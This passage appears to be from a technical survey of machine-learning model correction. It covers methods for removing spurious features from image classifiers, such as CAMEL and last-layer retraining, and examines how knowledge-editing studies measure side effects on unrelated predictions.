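$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in Z_y} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_z)\,\|\,\tilde m\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,\tilde m\big)$$

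The part $\mathcal{L}_s$ makes the predictions for the translated versions agree with each other. The part $\mathcal{L}_t$ ties them to the prediction for the original photograph, so that the classifier learns to ignore flaws introduced by the generators. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAMEL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SGDRO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_t\big)$$

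Suppose the classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 for an image of a lesion with a bandage and 0.5 for the same image without the bandage. The average is 0.7, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ is about 0.10. $\mathcal{L}_s$ is zero only when the two probabilities are equal.

### What the theorem assumes

Goel and colleagues support the consistency loss with a theorem about mutual information. In the theorem's setup, every image belongs to a coupled set $[X]$, such as the same lesion with and without a bandage. The mutual information $I(\hat Y; Z \mid [X])$ measures how much the prediction $\hat Y$ reveals about the subgroup $Z$ once the lesion is known. If it is zero, the bandage has no effect on the prediction.

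This quantity equals the disagreement between the classifier's predictions for the two true versions. Real data rarely contain both versions, so for two subgroups per class the theorem gives an upper bound that uses translated images:

$$I(\hat Y; Z \mid [X]) \le \mathbb{E}\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_s} + \sum_{z \in Z_y} \sqrt{\mathcal{L}^{z}_{\mathrm{CG}}}\Big)^2$$

The term $\mathcal{L}^{z}_{\mathrm{CG}}$ measures how far the translated images of subgroup $z$ are from real ones. In the proof, the square root of this kind of disagreement behaves like a distance, so the distance between the predictions for two true versions can't exceed the length of a path through their translated counterparts. If the translations are perfect and the classifier treats them alike, the subgroup feature no longer influences its predictions.

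The theorem assumes that every image has a counterpart in the other subgroup, equally likely to occur and identical in everything that matters for the class. This is reasonable for bandages and backgrounds but harder to accept for the celebrity faces, where the subgroups are men and women and no particular woman is the counterpart of a given man. The bound also requires an ideal discriminator that compares each translated image with its original, but the experiments used a standard CycleGAN, whose cycle loss compares pixels. So the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee anything about the trained classifiers.

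The theorem also does not concern accuracy. A classifier that labels every lesion benign is unaffected by bandages, so accuracy has to come from the classification loss.

A controlled test with handwritten digits supports the idea. In the training set, nearly all odd digits had a zigzag line through them, and almost no even digits did. Goel and colleagues estimated how much information about the line the trained networks' features contained within each class, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. The estimate was 0.67 for ordinary training, with a worst-subgroup accuracy of 71.47 percent. It was 0.33 for group-robust training, with an accuracy of 93.31 percent, and 0.02 for CAMEL, with an accuracy of 97.77 percent.

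### Waterbirds: an even result

On Waterbirds, worst-subgroup accuracy was 72.71 percent with ordinary training, 83.81 percent with group-robust training and 89.12 percent with CAMEL. The accuracies for the four subgroups, averaged over three runs, show where the change came from:

| Training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
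| Ordinary | 98.92% | 75.12% | 72.71% | 94.95% |
| Group-robust | 94.46% | 83.81% | 88.19% | 92.36% |
| CAMEL | 90.84% | 90.40% | 89.69% | 89.58% |

With CAMEL, the background made almost no difference. The gap between the two subgroups was 0.43 points for landbirds and 1.04 for waterbirds, compared with more than 20 points for each class under ordinary training.

CAMEL's lead over group-robust training is less certain, because Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4 percent with that method on the same data set. Goel and colleagues point out that the earlier work cropped the images, which makes the task easier by removing some of the misleading background. But ordinary training scored 72.71 percent on their uncropped images and 63.7 percent on the cropped ones, so cropping can't be the whole explanation, and differences in tuning probably matter too.

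### Skin cancer: a gain on images without bandages

On the ISIC images, Goel and colleagues measured worst-subgroup accuracy and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Training | Worst-subgroup accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.59% | 92.48% |
| Group-robust | 64.97% | 89.50% |
| CAMEL | 77.45% | 92.47% |

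Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.59 percent with ordinary training to 78.86 percent with CAMEL. The test set contains 239 malignant images, so the classifier trained with CAMEL identified about 32 more of them correctly.

None of those 239 images shows a bandage, so the result doesn't measure performance on the case that motivated the work, a malignant lesion next to a bandage. CAMEL also did not train on such images, because it translated only benign ones. Goel and colleagues made an artificial test set by pasting bandages onto malignant images. They used it to produce heat maps of the parts of an image that influence the prediction, but did not report the classifier's accuracy on it. In their example, the influence moved from the bandage to the lesion.

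CAMEL left AUROC unchanged, meaning it ranked the images no better than ordinary training did, so part of its gain may simply come from classifying more images as malignant. Lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold would also find more cancers but also cause more false alarms, and Goel and colleagues do not test this simpler remedy. On the other hand, the ordinary classifier's ranking benefits from bandages, which identify almost half of the benign test images as benign. A classifier that reaches the same AUROC without using bandages must get more information from the lesions.

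CAMEL still had higher worst-subgroup accuracy than ordinary training when Goel and colleagues selected the training settings by AUROC, at 66.67 percent compared with 52.93 percent. However, the result for ordinary training varied greatly between runs.

### Which parts of the method matter

Goel and colleagues replaced the CycleGAN on Waterbirds with two alternatives. One enforced consistency between real images from different subgroups of the same class, which usually show different birds. The other used generic distortions, such as rotations, cut-outs and colour changes. The table gives worst-subgroup accuracy for three strengths of the consistency loss:

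| Images compared | $\lambda$ = 20 | $\lambda$ = 50 | $\lambda$ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from both subgroups | 74.22% | 71.88% | 74.22% |
| Generic distortions | 87.50% | 88.54% | 79.17% |
| CycleGAN translations | 82.03% | 83.33% | 89.06% |
| CycleGAN translations and distortions | 89.06% | 90.62% | 53.45% |

Only the CycleGAN translations benefited from a strong consistency loss. This agrees with the theory, since a classifier should give identical predictions only for images whose sole difference is the background. But generic distortions at $\lambda$ = 50 came within about half a point of the best result for translations alone. The CycleGAN more clearly reduced the gap between subgroups, which was 3.13 points compared with 6.48.

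Adding the translated images to ordinary training, without the new losses, raised worst-subgroup accuracy only from 72.71 to 76.88 percent. About 12 points of CAMEL's 16-point gain therefore depended on how it trained with the images. The exact form of the consistency loss mattered less, since replacing it with either of two earlier versions lowered accuracy by 2.50 or 0.83 points.

### Whether this is a patch

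A software patch changes an existing program, whereas CAMEL trains a new classifier. The new classifier starts from weights trained on ImageNet, as the ordinary classifier does, and neither it nor the CycleGANs use the faulty classifier. Developers could therefore run the whole procedure without training a faulty classifier first, as long as they knew which feature was likely to mislead one and had labelled the training images for that feature.

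Unlike Editable Training and MEND, CAMEL has no loss term that preserves earlier predictions. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98.92 to 90.84 percent, or about 182 more errors on that subgroup's 2,255 test images. This would be a large side effect for an editor meant to correct one prediction, since even a plain gradient edit on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points.

If the goal is equal performance across subgroups, the lost accuracy on the strong subgroups is part of the repair. The ordinary classifier was so accurate on landbirds on land partly because it relied on the background, and that reliance also caused its errors on landbirds on water. The two weak subgroups gained about 450 correct predictions on the test set, while the two strong ones lost about 220.

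The appropriate standard depends on where the classifier will be used. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, whereas 73 percent of the training images show landbirds on land. If new photographs had the same mix as the training set, the ordinary classifier would get about 3 percent of them wrong, and CAMEL's would get between 9 and 10 percent wrong. A user who cares about the total number of errors would then do better to keep the ordinary classifier. For skin cancer, the kind of error matters too, because missing a malignant lesion is much worse than raising a false alarm.

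### Keeping the faulty network and replacing its last layer

Last-layer retraining is closer to an edit. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network with ordinary training learns to recognise the birds well, even though it relies on the background. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. For a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 94 percent.

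So the error comes largely from the last layer, which gives the background too much weight. Suppose the bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer adds the bird feature to twice the background feature. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier calls it a landbird. If the layer instead gives the bird a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the classifier correctly calls it a waterbird.

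Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups in the validation data has 133 images, so a balanced set can have 532. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the layer ten times, each time on a random balanced set, and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Mean accuracy, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. The method still needs group labels, but only for the small set, and it takes minutes even for large ImageNet networks.

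Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding or reweighting examples until the groups are balanced works as well as more elaborate methods. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, training on an equal number of images from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent on Waterbirds. The smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so the balanced set contained only 224 of the 4,795 training images. That accuracy nearly equals CAMEL's 89.12 percent, although the two experiments prepared the images differently. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter much more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

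Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, concluded from tests on medical data that last-layer retraining can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading features. According to *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), earlier work on reweighting found that exact balance between groups is not always best. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) presents MARLA, a method that needs no group labels and restricts changes in the last layer to a few directions. Language-model editing methods place similar limits on weight changes.

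### Generated images in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, have since replaced CycleGANs. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses one to repair classifiers without subgroup labels. It first groups the images of each class into clusters by appearance, which often correspond to backgrounds or other misleading features. It then adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images for each cluster, generates more images for the rare clusters, and trains a classifier on the real and generated images together. Finally, it retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

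Their comparison of worst-group accuracy includes Diffusion Driven Balancing (DDB), a 2025 method that also generates images:

| Method | Uses group labels or a balanced validation set | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| SAGE | No | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DDB | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% |

In three years of further work, methods that use labels improved by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and not at all on the face images. The progress was in methods that do almost as well without labels. SAGE still lowers accuracy elsewhere, with average accuracy on the face images falling from 95.5 to 90.1 percent.

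As with CAMEL, the generated images helped little on their own. Adding them to the training set raised SAGE's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2 to 77.5 percent, nearly the same gain as CycleGAN images gave in 2020. Most of the remaining improvement came with the new last layer. Images from an unadapted Stable Diffusion lowered worst-group accuracy to 70.5 percent.

The problem is harder when a subgroup has no training examples, like the malignant lesions with bandages. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that methods that depend on examples from the rare groups fail on a version of Waterbirds without them. Last-layer retraining is one such method, because it needs a balanced set, which can't be assembled without those groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) avoids this problem by training the image representation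 in advance to be insensitive to backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90 percent even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land.

### Editing the bandage rule directly

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also edits a classifier's weights directly to correct for the coloured patches in the ISIC images. It starts from the faulty classifier and a few pairs of images, each a photograph with a patch and a copy with the patch covered by clean skin from elsewhere in the picture. The edit has the same rank-one form as ROME's. The key comes from the photograph with the patch and the new value from the cleaned copy, so the edited layer responds to the patch as if it were ordinary skin. The method estimates which layer contributes most to the error, edits it and checks the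 result. It repeats this until the predictions for the original and cleaned images are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

| Classifier | All images | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Edited with 10 cleaned images | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The last two columns refer to the class in which the patches occur. The edit reduced the gap from 26 points to 1.5 without reducing overall accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on twice as many images left a gap of 11.5 points. But the edit narrowed the gap only by lowering accuracy on the images with patches. It removed the shortcut without making the classifier better at recognising the lesions, whereas CAMEL raised accuracy on the weakest subgroup.

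Yang, Akhtar and colleagues trace their method to the rank-one edits of image generators that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2020, and to later work that applied these edits to classifiers. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues cite model patching, so their work addresses the same problems but does not descend directly from it.

The dangerous case is still a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which *S²COPE* (2026) tested directly. Its classifier uses visual concepts that a vision-language model discovers in the images, including "orange circular marker". When the researchers inserted a patch into malignant images that the classifier had classified correctly, it misclassified 74.9 percent of them. They then used the discovered concepts to remove images with patches from the training data and retrained the final classifier. Inserting a patch still caused errors in 59.9 percent of cases.

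## Measuring what an edit changes elsewhere

Unlike model patching, which changes many predictions on purpose, an edit to one image label or one fact should leave every unrelated prediction unchanged. The papers from 2020 and 2021 shared this aim but measured it in different ways, and some of their measures can stay nearly constant while hundreds of predictions change.

### Drawdown and the balance of errors

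Sinitsin and colleagues define locality as few changed predictions on a control set $X_c$ of unrelated inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(x,\hat\theta) \neq f(x,\theta)\big] \to \min$$

The bracket equals 1 when the edited and original networks disagree and 0 when they agree, so the expression is the share of predictions that the edit changes. However, the reported results give drawdown, the change in test error.

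Suppose a classifier is tested on 10,000 images before and after an edit. The edit makes it wrong on 150 images that it used to get right, and right on 140 that it used to get wrong. Test error rises by 10 images, or 0.1 percentage points, although at least 290 predictions changed. Any images that moved from one wrong class to another would add to the 290 without affecting the error.

Let $a$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong, $b$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that go from one wrong class to another. Then

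$$\text{drawdown} = a - b, \qquad \text{changed predictions} = a + b + c$$

Drawdown therefore gives a minimum for the number of changed predictions. The maximum depends on how many mistakes the network made before the edit, since $b + c$ can't exceed the original error rate. The ResNet-18 with Editable Training had an error rate of 6.31 percent and a drawdown of 0.86 points, so an average edit changed between 86 and about 1,350 of the network's 10,000 predictions. Reaching the upper figure would require the edit to correct every existing mistake, so the actual number is probably much closer to 86, though it can't be determined from drawdown alone.

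The paper also defines drawdown as the mean absolute difference in error. Under a literal reading of this definition, an edit that lowers test error by a point counts the same as one that raises it by a point.

### Averaging over changed and unchanged facts

In the plain average that Zhu and colleagues use, one of 32 changed facts counts as much as 1,063 of the others.

Their tests on Facts as Experts, the model with an explicit memory, show the effect. Rewriting only the memory entries gave an average of 53.63 percent. Fine-tuning both the last Transformer block and the weights around the memory gave 81.25 percent on the changed facts and 41.06 percent on the others, an average of 61.16 percent. The second model is clearly better by this measure, although it gained 11 facts and lost about 6,600. However, a milder edit that lost only 3 points on the other facts had the highest average.

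Like drawdown, accuracy on the other facts doesn't change when an edit replaces one wrong answer with another. The fine-tuned BERT got about half of the T-REx questions wrong before any edit, so an edit could change many of its answers this way.

For CounterFact, Meng, Bau and colleagues combined their scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. Unconstrained fine-tuning of GPT-J, which made most answers about similar subjects wrong, has an ordinary average of 69.0 but a harmonic mean of 25.5, barely above the unedited model's 23.6.

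### Retain accuracy and stable probabilities

De Cao and colleagues count the predictions that stay the same after an edit, whether they are right or wrong. They do this because developers may have analysed and tested a model's predictions extensively before putting it into a product. Any changed prediction makes part of that work out of date, even if the new answer is better.

They report retain accuracy, the share of other answers that an edit leaves unchanged, alongside the share of the original accuracy that the edit loses. The two can differ widely. In question answering, fine-tuning all layers removed only 4.5 percent of the model's original accuracy but changed 32 percent of its other answers. Fine-tuning the first layer removed 0.41 percent and changed almost 9 percent.

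On fact-checking, fine-tuning all layers changed 13.05 percent of the other predictions and reduced accuracy by 2.25 percent of its original value. With only two labels, every changed prediction either creates an error or corrects one. If both figures describe the same claims, at most 7.65 percent of the predictions went from right to wrong and at least 5.4 percent went from wrong to right, so more than four fifths of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

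Retain accuracy also misses some changes, because it counts only changes of label. Suppose a fact-checking model gives a claim a 95 percent probability of being true, and an edit lowers this to 60 percent. The label is still "true", so retain accuracy doesn't change. But a product that sends claims below 80 percent to a human reviewer would now send this one. De Cao and colleagues therefore want the probabilities to stay the same too, so that users don't have to recalibrate the model by adjusting its probabilities until they match how often it is right.

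"Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models" plots each claim's logit before an edit against its logit afterward. For a model with two labels, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero at 50 percent, 0.41 at 60 percent and 2.94 at 95 percent. If an edit changed nothing else, every point would lie on the diagonal. Fine-tuning all layers moved many points off the diagonal, including many whose label stayed the same. The learned editor with a norm constraint preserved almost none of the original logits. With KnowledgeEditor, most points stayed on the diagonal, and the labels that flipped mainly belonged to claims with logits near zero, where the model had already been unsure.

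In fact-checking, high retain accuracy is weaker evidence that an edit changed little elsewhere than it is in question answering. A two-label classifier's probabilities can shift a lot without crossing 50 percent and changing the predicted label, whereas a small shift can change the top-ranked answer of a model that generates text.

### Negative flips in classifier updates

Developers of image classifiers met the same problem when they replaced an old model with a new one. In the Amazon paper *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues call an image a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one doesn't. The negative flip rate, $a$ in the notation above, is the share of such images in the test set. They give the example of photo-management software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels pictures that the old version labeled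 correctly. Users notice these new mistakes, and other software that depends on the old outputs may break.

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 twice on the same ImageNet data. Test error was 30.24 percent the first time and 30.29 percent the second, but 6.44 percent of the test images were negative flips, which the first model classified correctly and the second got wrong. On 50,000 images, that is about 3,200 new mistakes, although the total number of errors rose by only 25. Replacing AlexNet, from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced about 3 percent negative flips.

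This result also bears on retraining from scratch, which Sinitsin and colleagues had described as a workable but expensive way to correct a mistake. Retraining looks almost harmless when measured by drawdown, at 0.05 points, compared with 3.89 points for a gradient edit of an unprepared ResNet-18 on ImageNet. But retraining caused 6.44 percent negative flips. The edit must have caused at least 3.89 percent, and could have caused more or fewer than retraining did.

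To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues train the new model partly to imitate the old one, with more weight on images that the old one classified correctly:

$$\sum_i \big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y^{\mathrm{old}}_i = y_i]\big)\, D_i$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far apart the two models' outputs are on image $i$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, an image the old model classified correctly counts six times as much as one it misclassified. The negative flip rate fell to 2.35 percent, while test error rose slightly to 30.47 percent. Imitating the old model equally on all images gave a negative flip rate of 3.90 percent. An earlier technique for backward compatibility, which aligns the new model's internal representation with the old one's, left the rate at 6.39 percent.

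*ELODI* (2022), a paper on the same problem, notes that negative flips include confident mistakes by the new model as well as cases near the boundary between classes, but KnowledgeEditor's flips were mostly near the boundary. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness, since an update can also make a model easier to fool on inputs where the old model was secure.

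### MEND's KL measure and its random control inputs

Mitchell and colleagues define locality by the KL divergence on unrelated inputs, which also registers changes in probability. For the claim that fell from 95 to 60 percent, it is 0.33. The measures treat each kind of change to an unrelated prediction differently:

| Change | Drawdown | Negative flip rate | Retain accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
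| Right to wrong | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Wrong to right | Benefit | Not counted | Harm | Harm |
| One wrong answer to another | Not counted | Not counted | Harm | Harm |
| Same answer, different probability | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Harm |

A developer who wants fewer mistakes may not want to penalise changes from wrong answers to right ones, but one who has already tested the model may want to know about all four kinds of change.

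Calculating the KL divergence over every possible written answer would take too much computation, so Mitchell and colleagues compare the original and edited models only on the known correct answer. If the control question asks which fictional work the character Dennis Rickman belongs to, they compare the models' predictions for each token of "EastEnders", given the correct tokens before it. This doesn't measure what the edited model would write after a wrong first token. Their results tables give drawdown instead of the divergence.

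A larger gap comes from the choice of control inputs. Mitchell and colleagues draw them at random, regardless of the edit. For an edit about whether Nepal borders France, one control input is a statement about the regions of Belgium. Side effects are most likely on questions much closer to the edit, as their own examples show. They used MEND to edit a T5 model with 770 million weights so that it would name Opel as the maker of the Astra. The model still gave the correct makers of the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. After an edit that named Michael Jackson as the artist of *Thriller*, it also named him as the artist of AC/DC's *Back in Black*. Mitchell and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

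Damage to a few inputs barely shows in a random sample. If an edit spoils 50 out of 50,000 possible questions, a sample of 1,000 contains one of them on average, and measured accuracy falls by at most about 0.1 points. Averaging the KL divergence also obscures such damage. A divergence of 5 on an input means a completely different prediction, but if it occurs on one input in a thousand and the rest are unchanged, the average is the same as for a negligible 0.005 on every input.

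### Neighbouring subjects

Meng, Bau and colleagues showed how much testing on random questions misses. On zsRE, they asked GPT-2 XL one unrelated question after each edit. The unedited model answered 24.2 percent of these questions correctly, and the edited models scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent with every editor they used.

The control questions in CounterFact were chosen to be as close to the edit as possible. If an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the test asks about other people whose mother tongue is French, such as Montesquieu. These neighbours share both the relation and the old answer with the edited fact, so an editor that pushes the model towards "English" whenever someone asks about a mother tongue will fail. Each edit comes with about ten such prompts, and the score is the share of them for which the model still finds the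 true answer more probable than the inserted one.

| Editor on GPT-2 XL | zsRE: random questions | CounterFact: neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4% | 70.3% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 24.1% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on the same data set | 24.1% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 24.2% | 75.4% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so scores can be compared only within a column. MEND and ROME are practically equal on random questions. On neighbours, MEND made the inserted answer more probable than the true one in most cases, while ROME did little damage. Training MEND on CounterFact made it much worse, perhaps because its locality loss protects random inputs and does not train it to distinguish one subject from another.

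The models' generated text shows the same failure. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Using KnowledgeEditor or MEND to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine made the model describe Millikan as working in medicine too. After the same edit with ROME, the model still called him an astronomer, which is wrong, but the edit was not meant to correct that.

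Random zsRE questions have stayed in use all the same, for example in the 2026 tests of HoReN.

### Mentioning the edited fact first

ROME's good result on neighbours depended on prompts that never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to edit a version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before prompting for Barack Obama's birthplace, the edited model answered "Rome". They call such intrusive edits "loud facts".

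To measure this, they built CounterFact+, which puts a statement of the edited fact before each neighbour prompt. The prompt about Montesquieu now begins by saying that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The table gives the neighbour scores on both sets of prompts:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact+ | GPT-J: CounterFact | GPT-J: CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
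| None | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Edited models should therefore be compared with unedited ones on the same prompts. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 2 points below the unedited model on the old test and 38 points below it on CounterFact+. The gap grew from 1 to 20 points for MEMIT and from 7 to 14 for constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning, the 2020 method, went from doing the most damage of the three to doing the least, although it remains weak on paraphrases.

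A likely reason is that ROME ties the new value to the subject's name. A prompt without the name hardly triggers this value. Once the name appears, the value becomes part of the context the model uses to predict all later words, including words about somebody else.

CounterFact's score also compares only two words, the true answer and the inserted one. After the Louvre edit, the model also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which this comparison does not measure. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a KL divergence over all possible next tokens. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, this divergence was 22 times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact. The divergence gives a slightly different ranking, with MEMIT a little ahead of constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL and behind it on GPT-J.

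But the published divergences are too small to be on the scale of the paper's formula. ROME's figure on CounterFact+ is 0.000033, which would limit any shift in the gap between two words' probabilities to less than one percentage point. The same paper reports an average shift of about 46 points in the gap between the true and the inserted word. The software may have divided the sum by the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which would not affect comparisons between editors or between the two sets of prompts.

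### Fluency and general ability

An edit can also damage abilities unrelated to facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested edited models' writing with a score that falls when a text repeats two- and three-word sequences. Unconstrained fine-tuning on CounterFact lowered GPT-J's score from 621.8 to 387.8. One passage from a GPT-2 XL model edited with KnowledgeEditor degenerated into repeating the word "medicine".

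Such checks complement the tests on neighbours but can't replace them. After a MEND edit, GPT-2 XL got most neighbours wrong, yet its fluency score was 624.2, almost the same as the unedited model's 626.6. The score also doesn't reflect finer differences. It was practically equal for ROME and constrained fine-tuning, although the volunteers had found the texts from constrained fine-tuning more fluent.

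In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider the usual locality tests too narrow to capture all of an edit's side effects. They cite several 2024 studies in which editing significantly harmed models' performance on other tasks. The LocFT-BF comparison covers some of these effects with tests of general ability, on which MEMIT cut Llama 3's score by more than half.

### Locality under realistic conditions

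Yang, Sun and colleagues also removed the help that the usual test gives the edited model with each answer. In their version, the model receives an ordinary instruction, writes the whole answer itself and decides when to stop, and another language model judges the result. They compared both procedures on existing data sets and on QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering sets. Their main finding concerns success on the corrected questions, which fell from 96 to 39 percent on QAEdit. The locality scores after a single edit of Llama 3 changed less:

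| Editor | QAEdit: usual test | QAEdit: realistic test | CounterFact: usual test | CounterFact: realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 91.7% | 61.0% | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| ROME | 98.2% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 88.1% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| GRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Yang, Sun and colleagues conclude that a single edit generally has little effect on a model's other abilities. The figures for ROME and MEMIT mostly support this, but the usual test missed about 6 to 9 points of damage from these editors, and more than 30 points from fine-tuning on QAEdit. The QAEdit scores are also optimistic for all the editors, because the control questions are chosen at random from zsRE. In these tests, the edited fact never appears before a question about something else, so they would not reveal a loud fact.

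GRACE's perfect locality score means little by itself. GRACE corrected less than 2 percent of the QAEdit questions in the realistic test, and an editor that almost never changes an answer will rarely change unrelated ones. Its score also raises the averages. After 1,000 successive edits, average locality on QAEdit was 35 percent in the usual test and 21 percent in the realistic one, but excluding GRACE lowers the realistic figure to about 4 percent.

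## Testing edits on realistic errors, similar inputs and many corrections

How much an edit damages a model's other outputs depends partly on the change requested. Sinitsin and colleagues assigned random labels in most of their image tests, but they point out that a user is far more likely to change "plane" to "bird" than to "truck" or "ship". They therefore repeated the ImageNet experiment with real errors.

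### Real errors in place of random labels

The errors came from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of 7,500 natural photographs that are particularly hard for neural networks to classify. A network without special preparation classified fewer than 1 percent of them correctly. However, the right class was usually among the 100 it ranked most probable out of 1,000, a group that would include a random label only one time in ten.

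Sinitsin and colleagues tried 1,000 separate edits, each to correct the network's label for one of these photographs, and all of them succeeded. They measured drawdown on the same 50,000 ordinary images as before.

| Preparation | Error before editing | Drawdown (points) | Extra errors per edit | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99% | 4.54 | 2,270 | 3.82 |
| Distillation only | 30.75% | 1.62 | 810 | 2.19 |
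| Editable Training, random labels | 30.79% | 0.314 | 157 | 2.59 |
| Editable Training, labels matched by rank | 30.76% | 0.146 | 73 | 2.15 |
| Editable Training, real errors | 30.86% | 0.167 | 84 | 2.24 |

Editable Training with random labels reduced the drawdown from realistic corrections by a factor of about five compared with distillation alone. The reduction was the same when the test edits also used random labels, so the benefit of the training carries over to realistic corrections.

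Drawdown was lower than with random labels, probably because the correct class starts closer to the top, so the edit has to change the output less. The distilled network needed 2.19 steps per edit here and 2.63 with random labels. The photographs may also be so unusual that their gradients overlap little with those of ordinary images. In that case, correcting a mistake on an ordinary image would cause more drawdown than was measured here.

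For the fourth row, Sinitsin and colleagues recorded how highly the network ranked the right class for each hard photograph. They then rehearsed edits on ordinary training images, choosing labels with the same distribution of ranks. This halved drawdown again. Rehearsing on 6,500 hard photographs that were not used in the test did no better. A realistic label therefore seems to matter more than a realistic image, although 6,500 photographs may have been too few to show the benefit. Developers still need some real errors to find out how the right answers rank.

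Work on language models mostly used replacement answers that were plausible but false. Zhu and colleagues replaced each object with another from the same relation, favouring frequent ones, so a new birthplace was usually a common one. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues took answers from a BART model's top predictions, and people then filtered them. One edit moved Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa. Choosing from top predictions, like matching by rank, favours answers to which a model already assigns fairly high probability.

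Their fact-checking edits were less demanding, because each claim received the label "true" or "false" with equal probability. About half of the requests would have matched the model's existing answer, so an editor that changed nothing would have scored about 0.5, which makes plain fine-tuning's score of 0.76 less impressive. De Cao and colleagues reversed the label every time, so all their edits required a change. Mitchell and colleagues also used MEND to correct real errors and found it reliable, but they support this with examples and give no success rate.

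### When a similar image should change too

An edit should also prevent the same mistake on similar inputs. To test this, Sinitsin and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 hard photographs with the most similar image in a test set, measuring similarity by the activations of another network, InceptionV3. They edited the classifier on five altered copies of the first image, then counted how often it predicted the new class for five altered copies of the second. The rate was 86.7 percent after Editable Training with random labels and 85.9 percent with labels matched by rank.

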